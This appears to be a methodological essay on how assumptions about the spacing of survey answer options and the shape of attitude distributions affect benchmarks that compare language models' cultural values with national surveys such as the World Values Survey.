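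Before centring, Anna's rating of security is lower than Ben's under every scoring. After centring, the order depends on whether the distance from 1 to 2 is larger than the distance from 3 to 5. Centring can therefore make a comparison between people depend on the scoring, even though it is a better way to compare their priorities. The order of two portraits within one person's answers doesn't depend on the scoring, so Anna rates security above achievement however one numbers the options.

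### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten survey questions to two dimensions and drew a map of the world's cultures. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and subjective well-being. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on this map, and many later studies have copied its method.

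The ten items have very different formats:

| Item | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 2 |
| Greater respect for authority | 3 |
| Signing petitions | 3 |
| Priorities for the country (post-materialist index) | 3 |
| Happiness | 4 |
| National pride | 4 |
| Qualities children should learn (autonomy index) | 5 |
| Importance of God | 10 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | 10 |
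| Justifiability of abortion | 10 |

The two indices combine several choices. For the post-materialist index, for example, respondents choose the two goals they consider most important from a list of four national goals, which include maintaining order and protecting freedom of speech.

Tao and colleagues used answers from 393,536 people, collected between 2005 and 2022. They standardised each item by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the items that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. After a rotation that makes the components easier to interpret, the first two became the axes of the map. Together they account for 39 percent of the variation, so 61 percent of it is not on the map at all. The official instructions then stretch and shift the two scores:

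horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

Tao and colleagues placed 107 countries and territories on the map by averaging over each one's respondents and survey years. They put the same ten questions to the models in up to ten wordings, standardised the replies with the survey's means and standard deviations, applied the same weights and averaged the results. They then measured the straight-line distance between each model's point and each country's.

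GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o moved closer to 71 percent of the countries, and its average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan dropped to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

Newer models show similar tendencies. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with five models whose weights are public:

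| Model | Average distance without a country in the prompt | With a country in the prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |

They also used a program to search for the instructions that minimise the distance. On countries not used in the search, the best instructions reduced Llama 4's distance to 0.82. The search builds the equal-spacing assumption into what it optimises, because it favours any wording that moves the model towards the coordinates that the codes produce.

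Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, three of them Chinese Qwen models, all fell in the self-expression half, but their exact positions were much less stable. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative wordings.

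### Where spacing enters the map

Standardising an item removes the starting point and overall range of its codes, so a ten-point question gives the same result whether its codes run in equal steps from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. The relative sizes of the gaps between codes still affect the mean, the standard deviation and therefore the standardised value of every option.

Suppose that 30 percent of people have signed a petition, 30 percent might do so and 40 percent never would. Three scorings give these standardised values:

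| Numbers for the options | Have signed | Might sign | Would never sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.32 | −0.12 | 1.08 |
| 1, 2, 4 | −1.17 | −0.39 | 1.17 |
| 1, 3, 4 | −1.44 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

With the original codes, a model that answers that it "might" sign a petition scores slightly on the self-expression side of the average. It scores further to that side if the second gap between codes is twice as wide as the first, and on the survival side if the first gap is twice as wide as the second.

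The spacing of the codes doesn't affect the trust question, because it has only two answers and standardising removes the size of the gap between them. If a quarter of people say that most people can be trusted, that answer gets −1.73 and the other 0.58, whether the codes are 1 and 2 or 1 and 10. An item with n values leaves n − 2 ratios between gaps undetermined. The map's ten items leave 34 undetermined in total, 24 of them from the three ten-point questions.

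The gaps also affect the correlations between the items, which principal component analysis uses to calculate the weights. Even the trust question's weight can change if different gaps on the other items change their correlations with it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) avoids this by weighting all the items on an axis equally, so that it treats people and models identically. The gaps still affect its results through the items' means and standard deviations.

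Other variants add further assumptions. Nguyen and Ahmad standardised country averages instead of individual answers. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so the same answer lies more standard deviations from the mean. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the survey questions with scenarios and measures the probability that a model chooses a given response. It rescales this probability to the original question's codes, so 0.5 becomes 5.5 on a question coded 1 to 10. This assumes that a model's probability of choosing the response rises linearly with people's ratings.

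### Correlations without answer codes

Statisticians can calculate a correlation between two ordinal questions without choosing numbers for the options. To calculate this polychoric correlation, they assume that a continuous attitude lies behind each question and that the two attitudes together follow a normal distribution. Cut-points on each attitude scale separate one option from the next, and they are worked out from the cumulative shares of answers. If 16 percent of people choose the lowest option, the first cut-point lies about one standard deviation below the mean. Statisticians then find the correlation between the attitudes that best reproduces how many people gave each combination of answers.

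Suppose that half of the people say yes to each of two yes-or-no questions and that a third say yes to both. If the attitudes were unrelated, only a quarter would say yes to both. The ordinary correlation between the answers is (1/3 − 1/4) ÷ 1/4, or 0.33. Now suppose that each answer reflects a normally distributed attitude, and that people above the median say yes. If the two attitudes have correlation r, the share who say yes to both is 1/4 + arcsin(r) ÷ (2π). Setting this equal to a third gives r = 0.5.

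The two results differ even though the spacing between options has no effect when there are only two. Sorting people into a few categories discards information, which usually weakens the correlation between their answers. The polychoric method estimates the correlation before that loss. Analyzing the map's ten items with polychoric correlations would probably give different weights and explain more than 39 percent of the variation.

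The method depends only on the number of people who gave each combination of answers, so renumbering the options leaves the result unchanged. But it assumes that attitudes are normally distributed, as does the ordered probit model for comparing groups. Polychoric correlations provide the weights of the items, but a researcher still has to turn each answer into a position on the map. Multiplying the new weights by the standardised codes would again treat the options as equally spaced. To avoid this, the researcher has to estimate the position from the cut-points as well.

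### What the map distances support

The claim that GPT-4o is nearest to Protestant Europe is fairly secure for broad regions. For Jordan to become nearer than Finland, different gaps between response options would have to overturn a difference of 3.9 units, almost as large as the whole distance to Jordan. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o always gave homosexuality the highest rating. When the model's answer is at the top of the scale, a country whose ratings are higher throughout than another's is certain to be nearer, whatever the gaps. Finland's ratings on this question are probably higher throughout than Jordan's, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it for the whole map, because a disagreement on one item can cancel out a disagreement on another.

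Within Europe, the claim is much weaker. GPT-4o's second-nearest country was Andorra, which is Catholic, at 0.21. A small change in the gaps or the prompt would probably erase the 0.01 difference. The result also depends on whether "nearest" refers to a country or to the centre of a region. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns answers to the region with the nearest centre, which may not be the region of the nearest country.

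"Improved for 71 percent of countries" counts the 76 countries that came closer, however small the change. Large changes, such as those for Jordan and Finland, would probably keep their direction under most plausible spacings of the response options. Small changes could reverse direction, so the 71 percent figure is uncertain. The weaker claim that most countries came closer is more secure, because at least 23 of the 76 would have to reverse before it became false.

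The claim that the distance fell by a third depends on the most assumptions. It compares two averages, and assuming different gaps between answer options would change both. It also depends on the relative weight of the two axes. Suppose a model is 2 units from a country horizontally and 1 unit vertically, and a new prompt halves the horizontal difference. The distance falls from 2.24 to 1.41, or by 37 percent. If the vertical scale were doubled, the same change in answers would reduce the distance by only 21 percent. The factors 1.81 and 1.61 are a convention for drawing the map, and the survey does not establish that one unit on the horizontal axis is as large a cultural difference as one on the vertical axis. The direction of the change has better support, since the average distance fell for all five models that Tao and colleagues tested and all five that Eren and colleagues tested.

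## How evenly spaced the answer options are

If a benchmark result fails the renumbering test, whether to believe it depends on how uneven the gaps between the options are. We can't measure the gaps from the answers alone, because an option like "rather important" may be popular either because many people hold that exact view or because the words cover a wide range of views. Researchers have therefore asked people what the words and numbers on a scale mean to them, mostly for scales of agreement and life satisfaction.

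### Rating the words

In 1995, interviewers in the United States and Germany asked people to rate phrases such as "strongly agree" on a line from 0 to 20, where 20 stood for the strongest agreement. Mohler, Smith and Harkness (1998), in *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales*, and Smith (2004), in *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages*, report the results from 117 Americans and 221 Germans. The average positions of five standard options were:

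| Option | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| Agree | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Disagree | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Strongly disagree | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The German figure for "agree" comes from Smith. Mohler and colleagues give a mean of 19.05 and a median of 18, which can't both be right. If half of the ratings are 18 or lower and none is above 20, the mean can't exceed 19.

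The American gaps between adjacent options are 2.8, 6.1, 6.4 and 2.0, so the widest is about three times the narrowest. Adding "strongly" changes the meaning much less than moving from "agree" to the neutral option. Some World Values Survey questions, such as whether men make better political leaders than women, omit the neutral option, which leaves gaps of 2.8, 12.5 and 2.0. The middle gap is then about six times as wide as the last.

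In the earlier example of two models, model B is closer to people if the gaps are equal, and model A is closer if the last gap is more than 1.5 times as wide as the first. If the four options run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the American ratings give a ratio of last to first gap of 0.7, so B is still closer. If the options run the other way, the ratio is 1.4 and B is only slightly closer, by 0.968 to 0.965. The German ratings for that order give a ratio of about 2, which makes A closer. Only about a hundred Americans rated each phrase, so their ratio of 1.4 is also hard to distinguish from 1.5.

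Importance questions don't have opposite sides the way agreement questions do, so their middle gap may be narrower, but the agreement ratings can still serve as a harsh test. If the four importance options had the American gaps of 2.8, 12.5 and 2.0, the Chinese average for friends would remain above the American one, but the difference, as a share of the scale's range, would shrink to about a seventh of its size under equal gaps. With these gaps, a model that always answers "rather important" would be closer to Germans than to Americans, the reverse of the equal-gap result.

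### Words on their own and words in a list

People in these studies rated each phrase separately, but survey respondents see the options together and in order, which seems to affect how they interpret them. In one experiment, Smith's interviewers asked people to rate seven phrases ranging from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of". The ratings rose steadily along that range for 72 percent of people when the phrases came in order, but for only 37 percent when the order was mixed. People may also space the options more evenly when they see them as a scale. Smith cites earlier research in which people treated the middle option as the midpoint even when its wording was clearly positive or negative.

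Smith also tested whether the unequal gaps affect research results. He replaced the codes 1 to 5 with the American ratings in 34 agreement questions about religion and the environment, and recalculated their correlations with each other and with characteristics such as age and education. The correlations hardly changed, and those that did mostly became slightly weaker. He suggests that either the original codes had made attitudes look more regular than they are, or respondents had already treated the options as evenly spaced.

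This result offers limited reassurance about benchmarks. If people choose the five options equally often, the codes and the ratings have a correlation of 0.99 (ignoring their opposite directions), so replacing one with the other can hardly affect most correlations. But benchmarks compare distances that may differ by only one or two hundredths, and a change of codes can easily affect differences that small.

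Casper (2013), in *Constructing Equal Distance Response Anchors*, found more even spacing with a different method. He asked 301 business students to sort lists of labels from most to least and converted the ranks into positions on a common scale. The gaps between the five agreement options, from "strongly disagree" upwards, were 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 1.4. With these gaps, the ratio of the last gap to the first is close to 1, and B stays ahead in either direction in the two-model example.

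Rankings are weaker evidence about distance than ratings because they only record which of two labels is stronger. The calculated distance between two labels depends on how consistently people order them and on how many other labels in the list fall between them. Casper's list had three labels between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree", but only one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Including more strong labels would probably have widened the outer gaps.

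The rankings are more useful for finding labels that people can hardly tell apart. In the European Social Survey's 21 portraits, the first of the six options is "very much like me", which scored 6.3. The third, "somewhat like me", scored 4.6, and the fourth, "a little like me", scored 4.4. The two steps from the first option to the third cover 1.7 points, so at least one of them is more than four times as wide as the 0.2-point step from the third to the fourth. A benchmark that codes the options from 1 to 6 treats all these steps as equal.

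Survey designers can choose labels whose meanings are more evenly spaced, as *Choosing Response Categories for Summated Rating Scales* (1976) recommended. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (Sönning, 2024) cites a 2007 study by Rohrmann in which English speakers judged the step from "hardly" to "slightly" to be about as large as the step from "considerably" to "highly". But Mohler and colleagues point out that long-running surveys tend to keep their wording. Translation adds further variation. *Agreement Answer Scale Design for Multilingual Surveys* (Villar, 2009) found that features of the labels in the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey differ between languages and countries.

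### How people use a numbered scale

Scales from 0 to 10 usually have words only at the ends, so there are no labels in between to rate. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, studied how people use such a scale for life satisfaction. They express the unevenness of the gaps as a single number:

C = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest standard deviation possible

C is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale.

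In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States how satisfied they were with their lives. Participants then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that they would not suggest even spacing. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked that people understood the task and corrected for those who had left the sliders near their starting points. The average C was 0.17. About 36 percent of participants said they had wanted equal spacing, and very few had a C above 0.5.

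Other methods gave broadly similar results:

| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| People place the numbers on a line with sliders | 0.17 |
| People state how large each gap seems | 0.12 |
| Randomised comparison: some people, chosen at random, receive an instruction to treat the scale as even, and the rest do not | 0.12 |
| People rate their own height from 0 to 10, then report it | 0.14 in both surveys |
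| People rate their own weight from 0 to 10, then report it | 0.17 and 0.24 |

The height and weight methods estimate spacing without asking people to think about it. If people who rate their height as 6 are on average two centimetres taller than those who choose 5, and those who choose 7 are on average four centimetres taller than those who choose 6, the gap between 6 and 7 is twice as wide as the gap between 5 and 6. This evidence applies to life satisfaction only if people use numbers in a similar way when rating it.

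A C of 0.17 on an eleven-point scale means that the standard deviation of the gaps is about half the average gap, though Kaiser and Lepinteur describe the departures from equal spacing as mild. Wide and narrow gaps can partly cancel out along the scale, leaving it close to even overall, and they can also cancel out between people. The slider figure averages each person's unevenness, and the researchers found little pattern in who spaced the numbers unevenly or where. The spacing that matters when comparing large groups is therefore probably more even than 0.17 suggests.

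### How much unevenness reverses a finding

Kaiser and Lepinteur then asked how many published findings would change direction if the gaps between answer options were unequal. Bond and Lang had argued in 2019 that some renumbering of the options could reverse virtually any finding from such scales. To see how uneven the gaps would have to be to reverse a finding, Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being, such as the relationship between income and life satisfaction.

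About 60 percent of the estimates change sign under at least one spacing that keeps the options in order. If C is limited to 0.15 to 0.20, the range they consider typical, the share falls to about 25 percent. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers leave out of their tables. Hardly any of the estimates that the papers discuss and that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level change sign within that limit.

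The sizes of effects are much less secure than their directions. Using data from 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for the lower life satisfaction of unemployed people, starting from a median income of $54,000. The answer was about $226,000 a year with equal gaps, but could be between $186,000 and $312,000 if C could be as high as 0.2. Benchmark claims such as "the distance fell by a third" are also about sizes.

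The problem extends beyond well-being. In 16 papers from five leading economics journals, changing the spacing between answer options could reverse 58 percent of the estimates for trust and 44 percent of those for political preferences, compared with 41 percent for well-being in the same journals. An estimate counts as reversible here if any spacing, however uneven, would reverse it.

The method itself carries over to benchmarks. Kaiser and Vendrik had shown in 2023 that an estimate can't change sign if it has the same sign at every cut, which is the same reasoning that guarantees some comparisons of averages and distances. When the signs differ, Kaiser and Lepinteur give a formula for the smallest C that removes the difference. For two models, let d(k) be model A's difference from people at cut k minus model B's, and let N be the number of options. If the required gaps are all positive,

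smallest C = |average of d(k)| ÷ √[(N − 2) × variance of d(k)]

For two averages, d(k) is the difference between the groups' cumulative shares. A large average difference makes a result harder to reverse, and differences that vary a lot between cuts make it easier. Applied to earlier examples, the formula gives:

| Result with equal gaps | Smallest C at which it can reverse |
|---|---|
| A model that always calls friends "rather important" is closer to Americans than to Germans | 0.10 |
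| Model B is closer to people than model A | 0.11 |
| The Chinese average for friends is higher than the American one | 0.36 |

The first two results could therefore reverse if the spacing is even fairly mildly uneven, provided the wide gaps are in the right places. The third could reverse only if the spacing is much more uneven.

The typical range of 0.15 to 0.20 doesn't apply directly to these four-option questions because it comes from an eleven-point scale, and the same C means less variation between gaps on a shorter scale. If the standard deviation of the gaps is half the average gap, C is 0.17 with eleven options but 0.35 with four. The American agreement ratings give a C of 0.26 for the five options and 0.59 for the four without the neutral one. Casper's rankings give 0.11 and 0.31, respectively. A four-option question can therefore fall well outside the range found for life satisfaction,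 even if people use numbers almost evenly.

### The same question on different scales

Researchers can also compare scales by asking similar groups the same question with different options. The eleventh round of the European Social Survey randomly assigned its respondents one of three versions of three climate questions, including how likely it is that governments in enough countries will act to reduce climate change. The versions were:

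| Numbers | Lowest number | Highest number |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Not at all likely | Extremely likely |
| 1–5 | Very likely | Not at all likely |
| 0–4 | Not at all likely | Very likely |

Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the groups should have nearly the same opinions. If 30 percent choose 0 or 1 on the 0–4 version and 30 percent choose 3 or lower on the 0–10 version, the cut between 1 and 2 on the short scale matches the cut between 3 and 4 on the long one. Repeating this for the other cuts shows how the five options divide the longer scale.

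This comparison measures one scale against the other, so it would show that both are evenly spaced only if other evidence showed that one of them is. The change in wording could also shift the answers, since "extremely likely" is stronger than "very likely". The two five-option versions have the same end labels, so they can be used to test whether reversing and renumbering the scale affects people's answers. Wightman and colleagues combined the three versions of each question into one for their alignment scores, so their results don't show these differences.

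The European Social Survey has run many other experiments with question formats. *Measurement quality of 67 common social sciences questions across countries and languages* (Poses, Revilla and colleagues, 2021) analysed 28 that measured each of several opinions with several methods. Such experiments estimate how strongly the answers reflect the opinion behind them. This differs from even spacing, since a question can separate people reliably even when its options are unevenly spaced.

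### How models use the options

Changing the answer format also changes what language models say. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* compares multiple-choice questions, agreement scales with 2 to 10 points, and questions without options. It tests three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 158 opinion questions and 360 questions about short stories. The models' ranking could change with the format.

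Mistral 7B was given a story in which a girl finds mathematics too easy and a boy fears failing it. It chose the boy when asked to pick who is bad at mathematics from three options. But when asked to rate the statement "The boy is bad at math" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), it answered 2, on the side of disagreement. The paper reporting this result also cites a 2026 study by Rupprecht and colleagues, in which reversing the options or altering the scale shifted models' answers, sometimes towards the last option.

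These experiments show that a model's answer depends on the scale, but they don't measure the gaps between the answer options. A model might place "agree" and "strongly agree" close together and still change its answer when the options are reordered. Researchers could ask the model to rate each label from 0 to 20, but its ratings may differ from how it uses the labels when answering a question.

The paper also found that only about 40 percent of its 158 OpinionQA questions about gender have clearly ordered answers. The others have a weak order or none. When answers have no order, the distance between their codes is meaningless however the codes are spaced.

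Models and people may also see different versions of the same scale. Wightman and colleagues' standard prompt gives the model a range of numbers and explains only the lowest and highest, whereas the survey labels every option of an agreement question. A respondent who chooses 2 has therefore chosen "agree", while a model that chooses 2 has chosen a number one step away from "agree strongly". On Smith's line, "agree" is at 16.0, but if the options were evenly spaced, the one next to "strongly agree" would be at about 14.5. The same numbered answer could therefore stand for slightly different opinions even if the model and the respondent understood the question in the same way.

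### Numbered scales and labelled options

Roughly even spacing is best supported for numbered scales with ten or eleven points. Numbered options look equally spaced, and studies using several methods with different weaknesses found only moderate departures from even spacing. A single unusual gap also matters less when there are nine or ten gaps, as long as the groups' answers don't differ mainly across that gap.

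Most of this evidence concerns life satisfaction, height and weight in Britain and the United States. In the World Values Survey's moral questions, moving from 1, "never justifiable", to 2 means giving up an absolute rule, so that step could be much wider than the step from 5 to 6. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people with more education spaced the numbers slightly more evenly, so results from two rich countries may not hold for the 66 countries in some benchmarks. A C of up to 0.2 is a reasonable starting point for checking results from these scales, and the moral questions can also be tested with a wider first gap.

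Equal spacing is harder to justify for fully labelled questions with four or five options. The ratings suggest that the gaps between five agreement options can differ by a factor of three, and that leaving out the neutral option can raise the factor to six. These figures may be too high for a real questionnaire, where people see the options as a list, but Casper's more even results come from a method that can't measure distance directly. A check on a four-option agreement question should therefore include a middle gap at least two to three times as wide as the outer ones, and a gap six times as wide as a harsh but realistic case.

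## Estimating the attitude behind the answers

Researchers can measure the spacing of answer options by asking people about it with ratings or sliders. Statisticians more often work from the survey answers alone. They assume that a continuous attitude lies behind each answer, as they do for polychoric correlations, and estimate where each group stands on it. The standard method, ordered probit, doesn't assign numbers to the options, so it doesn't assume equal spacing, but it does assume a shape for the distribution of attitudes.

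### From attitudes to answers

Suppose a question has three options, ordered from low to high. The attitudes within a group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with some mean and standard deviation, and two cut-points separate the options. People below the lower cut-point choose option 1, people above the upper one choose option 3, and everyone else chooses option 2. The cumulative share for option k is therefore

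F(k) = Φ((cut-point k − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. Subtracting neighbouring cumulative shares gives the probability of each option.

Researchers can't observe the attitudes directly, so they look for the mean, standard deviation and cut-points that best reproduce the answers. The answers don't determine all of these values. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a worked guide to a textbook chapter by John Kruschke, explains that the values trade off against each other. For example, adding 5 to the mean and to every cut-point leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. Researchers therefore fix two of the values, which only sets the scale's zero and unit. Here the first two cut-points are fixed at 0 and 1.

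With three options, the mean and standard deviation can be calculated directly from the response shares. Suppose 54.0 percent of a group choose the lowest option and 72.6 percent choose one of the lowest two. In a normal distribution, these shares lie below points 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the cut-points are half a standard deviation apart. The cut-points are at 0 and 1 on the attitude scale, so the standard deviation is 2. The cut-point at 0 is 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.2 units, above the mean, so the mean is −0.2.

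### When the average codes reverse the order

Now compare that group with others that have the same cut-points:

| Group | Mean attitude | Standard deviation | Shares of options 1, 2 and 3 | Average code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 50.0%, 47.7%, 2.3% | 1.52 |
| Wide, lower mean | −0.2 | 2 | 54.0%, 18.6%, 27.4% | 1.73 |
| Wide, same mean | 0 | 2 | 50.0%, 19.1%, 30.9% | 1.81 |
| Wide, much lower mean | −0.82 | 2 | 65.9%, 16.0%, 18.1% | 1.52 |

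The narrow group has a higher mean attitude than the group at −0.2 but a lower average code. The average codes also differ between the two groups whose mean attitude is 0, but not between the narrow group and the group at −0.82.

The errors arise because the same option stands for different attitudes in different groups. People who choose the lowest option are coded 1 in both groups, but their average attitude is −0.4 in the narrow group and −1.7 in the wide group with a mean of −0.2. Limiting how uneven the gaps are would not reveal the problem, because the average codes of these two groups change order only if the gap between options 1 and 2 is more than six times as wide as the gap between options 2 and 3.

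Language models tend to repeat the same answer while people disagree, so models often resemble the narrow group and populations the wide one. A wide spread pulls a population's average code towards the middle of the scale. This makes a population look higher than it is if most people lean towards the low end, and lower if most lean towards the high end. These errors can partly cancel out when a benchmark averages signed differences over many questions, but may not when it averages absolute distances.

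*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) demonstrates all three errors: false alarms, missed effects and reversals. A diagram in the paper plots the average code against the mean and spread of the attitude, and shows that groups with unequal spreads can produce each error. Liddell and Kruschke also looked at every article that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. All of those that analysed ordinal data, 68 according to *Ordinal Models*, had treated the codes as interval data.

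Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several items does not reduce the problem. In the example, if the narrow group and the group at −0.2 answered ten such questions, each with the same mean and spread as before, their average codes would still be 1.52 and 1.73. The extra questions would only make a researcher more confident in the wrong order. Liddell and Kruschke add that no check on the codes alone is sure to detect these errors, and they recommend using ordered probit or a similar model instead.

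### Ratings of generated text

A related problem arises when people rate computer-generated text. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied how often ordinal and interval analyses detect a real difference between two text-generating systems. They fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings of qualities such as fluency and informativeness, then used the estimated cut-points and variation to simulate experiments with 3 or 10 raters per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. The true difference between systems ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the average distance between neighbouring cut-points.

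For each combination, they ran 100 simulated experiments and analysed the ratings with ordered probit and a linear model that treats the codes as interval data. Both models accounted for individual raters' habits and for differences between texts. Ordered probit was always more likely to detect the difference, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it detected differences about as often as the linear model did with 100.

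In the real ratings, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were small, at less than three quarters of the distance between cut-points. With 100 texts and 3 ratings each, a researcher would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size 80 percent of the time, unless the ratings varied little.

The simulation somewhat favours ordered probit, because Howcroft and Rieser used that model to generate the data. It is also more about missed effects than reversals, because their model treats a difference between systems as a shift in the mean. A benchmark that compares a nearly unanimous model with a divided population has to estimate the spread of each as well as the mean. The simplest form of ordered probit, which gives all groups the same spread, would not correct the reversal in the table above.

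### The importance of friends under ordered probit

The following estimates apply the method to the World Values Survey question about friends. They use each country's first two cumulative shares, with the cut-points below and above "rather important" set at 0 and 1. A higher number means that friends matter less, as with the original codes.

| Country | Mean attitude | Standard deviation | Implied third cut-point |
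|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.15 | 0.61 | 1.74 |
| United States | 0.03 | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.78 |

The countries are in the same order as with the original codes. Americans differ more from each other than people in the other two countries do.

### Bond and Lang's objection

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang object that an estimate like this depends on the researcher's choice of a normal distribution. An attitude has no natural unit, so stretching its scale in any way that keeps people in the same order describes the answers equally well. In *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), they conclude that ordered probit can't establish which of two groups has the higher mean unless the groups' spreads are exactly equal.

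The argument uses a simple transformation. Replace every attitude x, and every cut-point, with e^(cx), where c is a positive number. Everyone stays in the same order and gives the same answer as before, but the upper end of the scale is now stretched. The mean of a group becomes

new mean = e^(c × old mean + ½ × c² × variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. As c grows, the variance matters more and more, and eventually the group with the wider spread has the higher mean. If that group already had the higher mean, stretching the lower end with −e^(−cx) reverses the order instead. Either way, the order changes when c passes

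c = 2 × difference between the means ÷ difference between the variances

counting both differences as positive. Only equal variances prevent a reversal. Two estimated variances are almost never exactly equal, and one group's attitudes can't stochastically dominate the other's if two normal distributions have different spreads.

The objection applies to the earlier example of a reversal. The narrow group's mean attitude is higher by 0.2, and the variances are 0.25 and 4, so a c of 0.11 is enough to put the wide group ahead. This stretch is very mild, since it would place the wide group's mean at about the 54th percentile of its distribution, whereas the mean American income is at the 74th, according to Bond and Lang (2018). The average codes therefore reverse the true order only if the normal scale is correct.

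A claim that survives renumbering can still fail this test. In an example from a 2016 draft by Bond and Lang, 20 percent of group A are "not too happy", 60 percent "pretty happy" and 20 percent "very happy", while the shares in group B are 19, 53 and 28 percent. Group B has fewer people in the lowest category and more in the highest, so its average is higher under every scoring that keeps the answers in order. But its estimated attitudes have a wider spread, 0.68 against 0.59, and the least happy 13 percent of B are unhappier than the least happy 13 percent of A. Stretching the lower end of the attitude scale far enough therefore gives A the higher mean attitude.

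Renumbering can't produce this result because it gives the same number to everyone who chooses an option, whereas Bond and Lang also allow attitudes to differ within an option. For friends, the American average code is higher than the German one under every scoring. Under ordered probit, stretching the "important" end with a c of about 1.7 would reverse the order of the two mean attitudes. The resulting distribution would be about as lopsided as that of American incomes. The reversal depends on the roughly 11 percent of Americans who value friends most, who would have to value them more than the corresponding Germans do. The survey contains no direct evidence of this because all of these people chose "very important".

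Bond and Lang ranked 59 countries by their answers to the World Values Survey's happiness question, and the ranking depended heavily on the shape they assumed for the distribution of happiness. Nigeria ranked fifth with normal distributions, first when they stretched the upper end and last when they stretched the lower end. Both stretched versions made happiness in the average country as lopsided as American wealth, and the two resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.19. Some countries' ranks changed less, with Iraq always in the bottom ten and Uzbekistan always between second and eighth.

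Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, we could rank almost no groups by their means, because the lowest and highest options have no outer limit. A person who is "not at all happy" could be unhappy to any degree. For a three-option question, Bond and Lang show that the order of two means is certain only if, among other conditions, nobody in the happier group chose the lowest option and nobody in the other group chose the highest. On the four-option question in the World Values Survey, Malaysia was the only country where respondents left any option unused.

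### The replies

Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, propose comparing medians. Stretching a scale leaves the same person in the middle, so it can't reverse the order of two medians. Because the median of a normal distribution equals its mean, researchers can keep their ordered probit estimates and interpret them as medians, provided the model allows for unequal spreads. Chen and colleagues argue that this preserves the conclusions of all nine well-known studies that Bond and Lang had selected.

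In the worked example, the narrow group's median is exactly at the lower cut-point and the wide group's is below it, so the narrow group's median is higher whatever the shape of the distributions. For friends, the median German answers "very important" and the median American "rather important", so the German median is also higher. But Americans and the Chinese have the same median answer, so their order still depends on the statistical model. Chen and colleagues developed a method for comparing medians without assuming a particular shape, but it needs information about how answers vary with other characteristics, which the share of people choosing each answer doesn't provide.

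The reply only partly solves the problem for benchmarks. If a model's median lies between the medians of two countries, stretching part of the scale can still change which country is nearer.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, question whether the required stretches of the scale are believable. They discuss the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. As income rose between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell. Average happiness would have risen with income if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as wide as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But no renumbering would make that rise statistically significant, even at the 10 percent level.

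Bond and Lang did obtain a significant rise, because their method also lets happiness change among people who choose the same option. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals highly speculative when no renumbering of the options could produce them. They also argue that people use response scales roughly linearly, although less so when there are only three options. Kaiser and Lepinteur reach a similar conclusion about the direction of effects, but not about their relative sizes.

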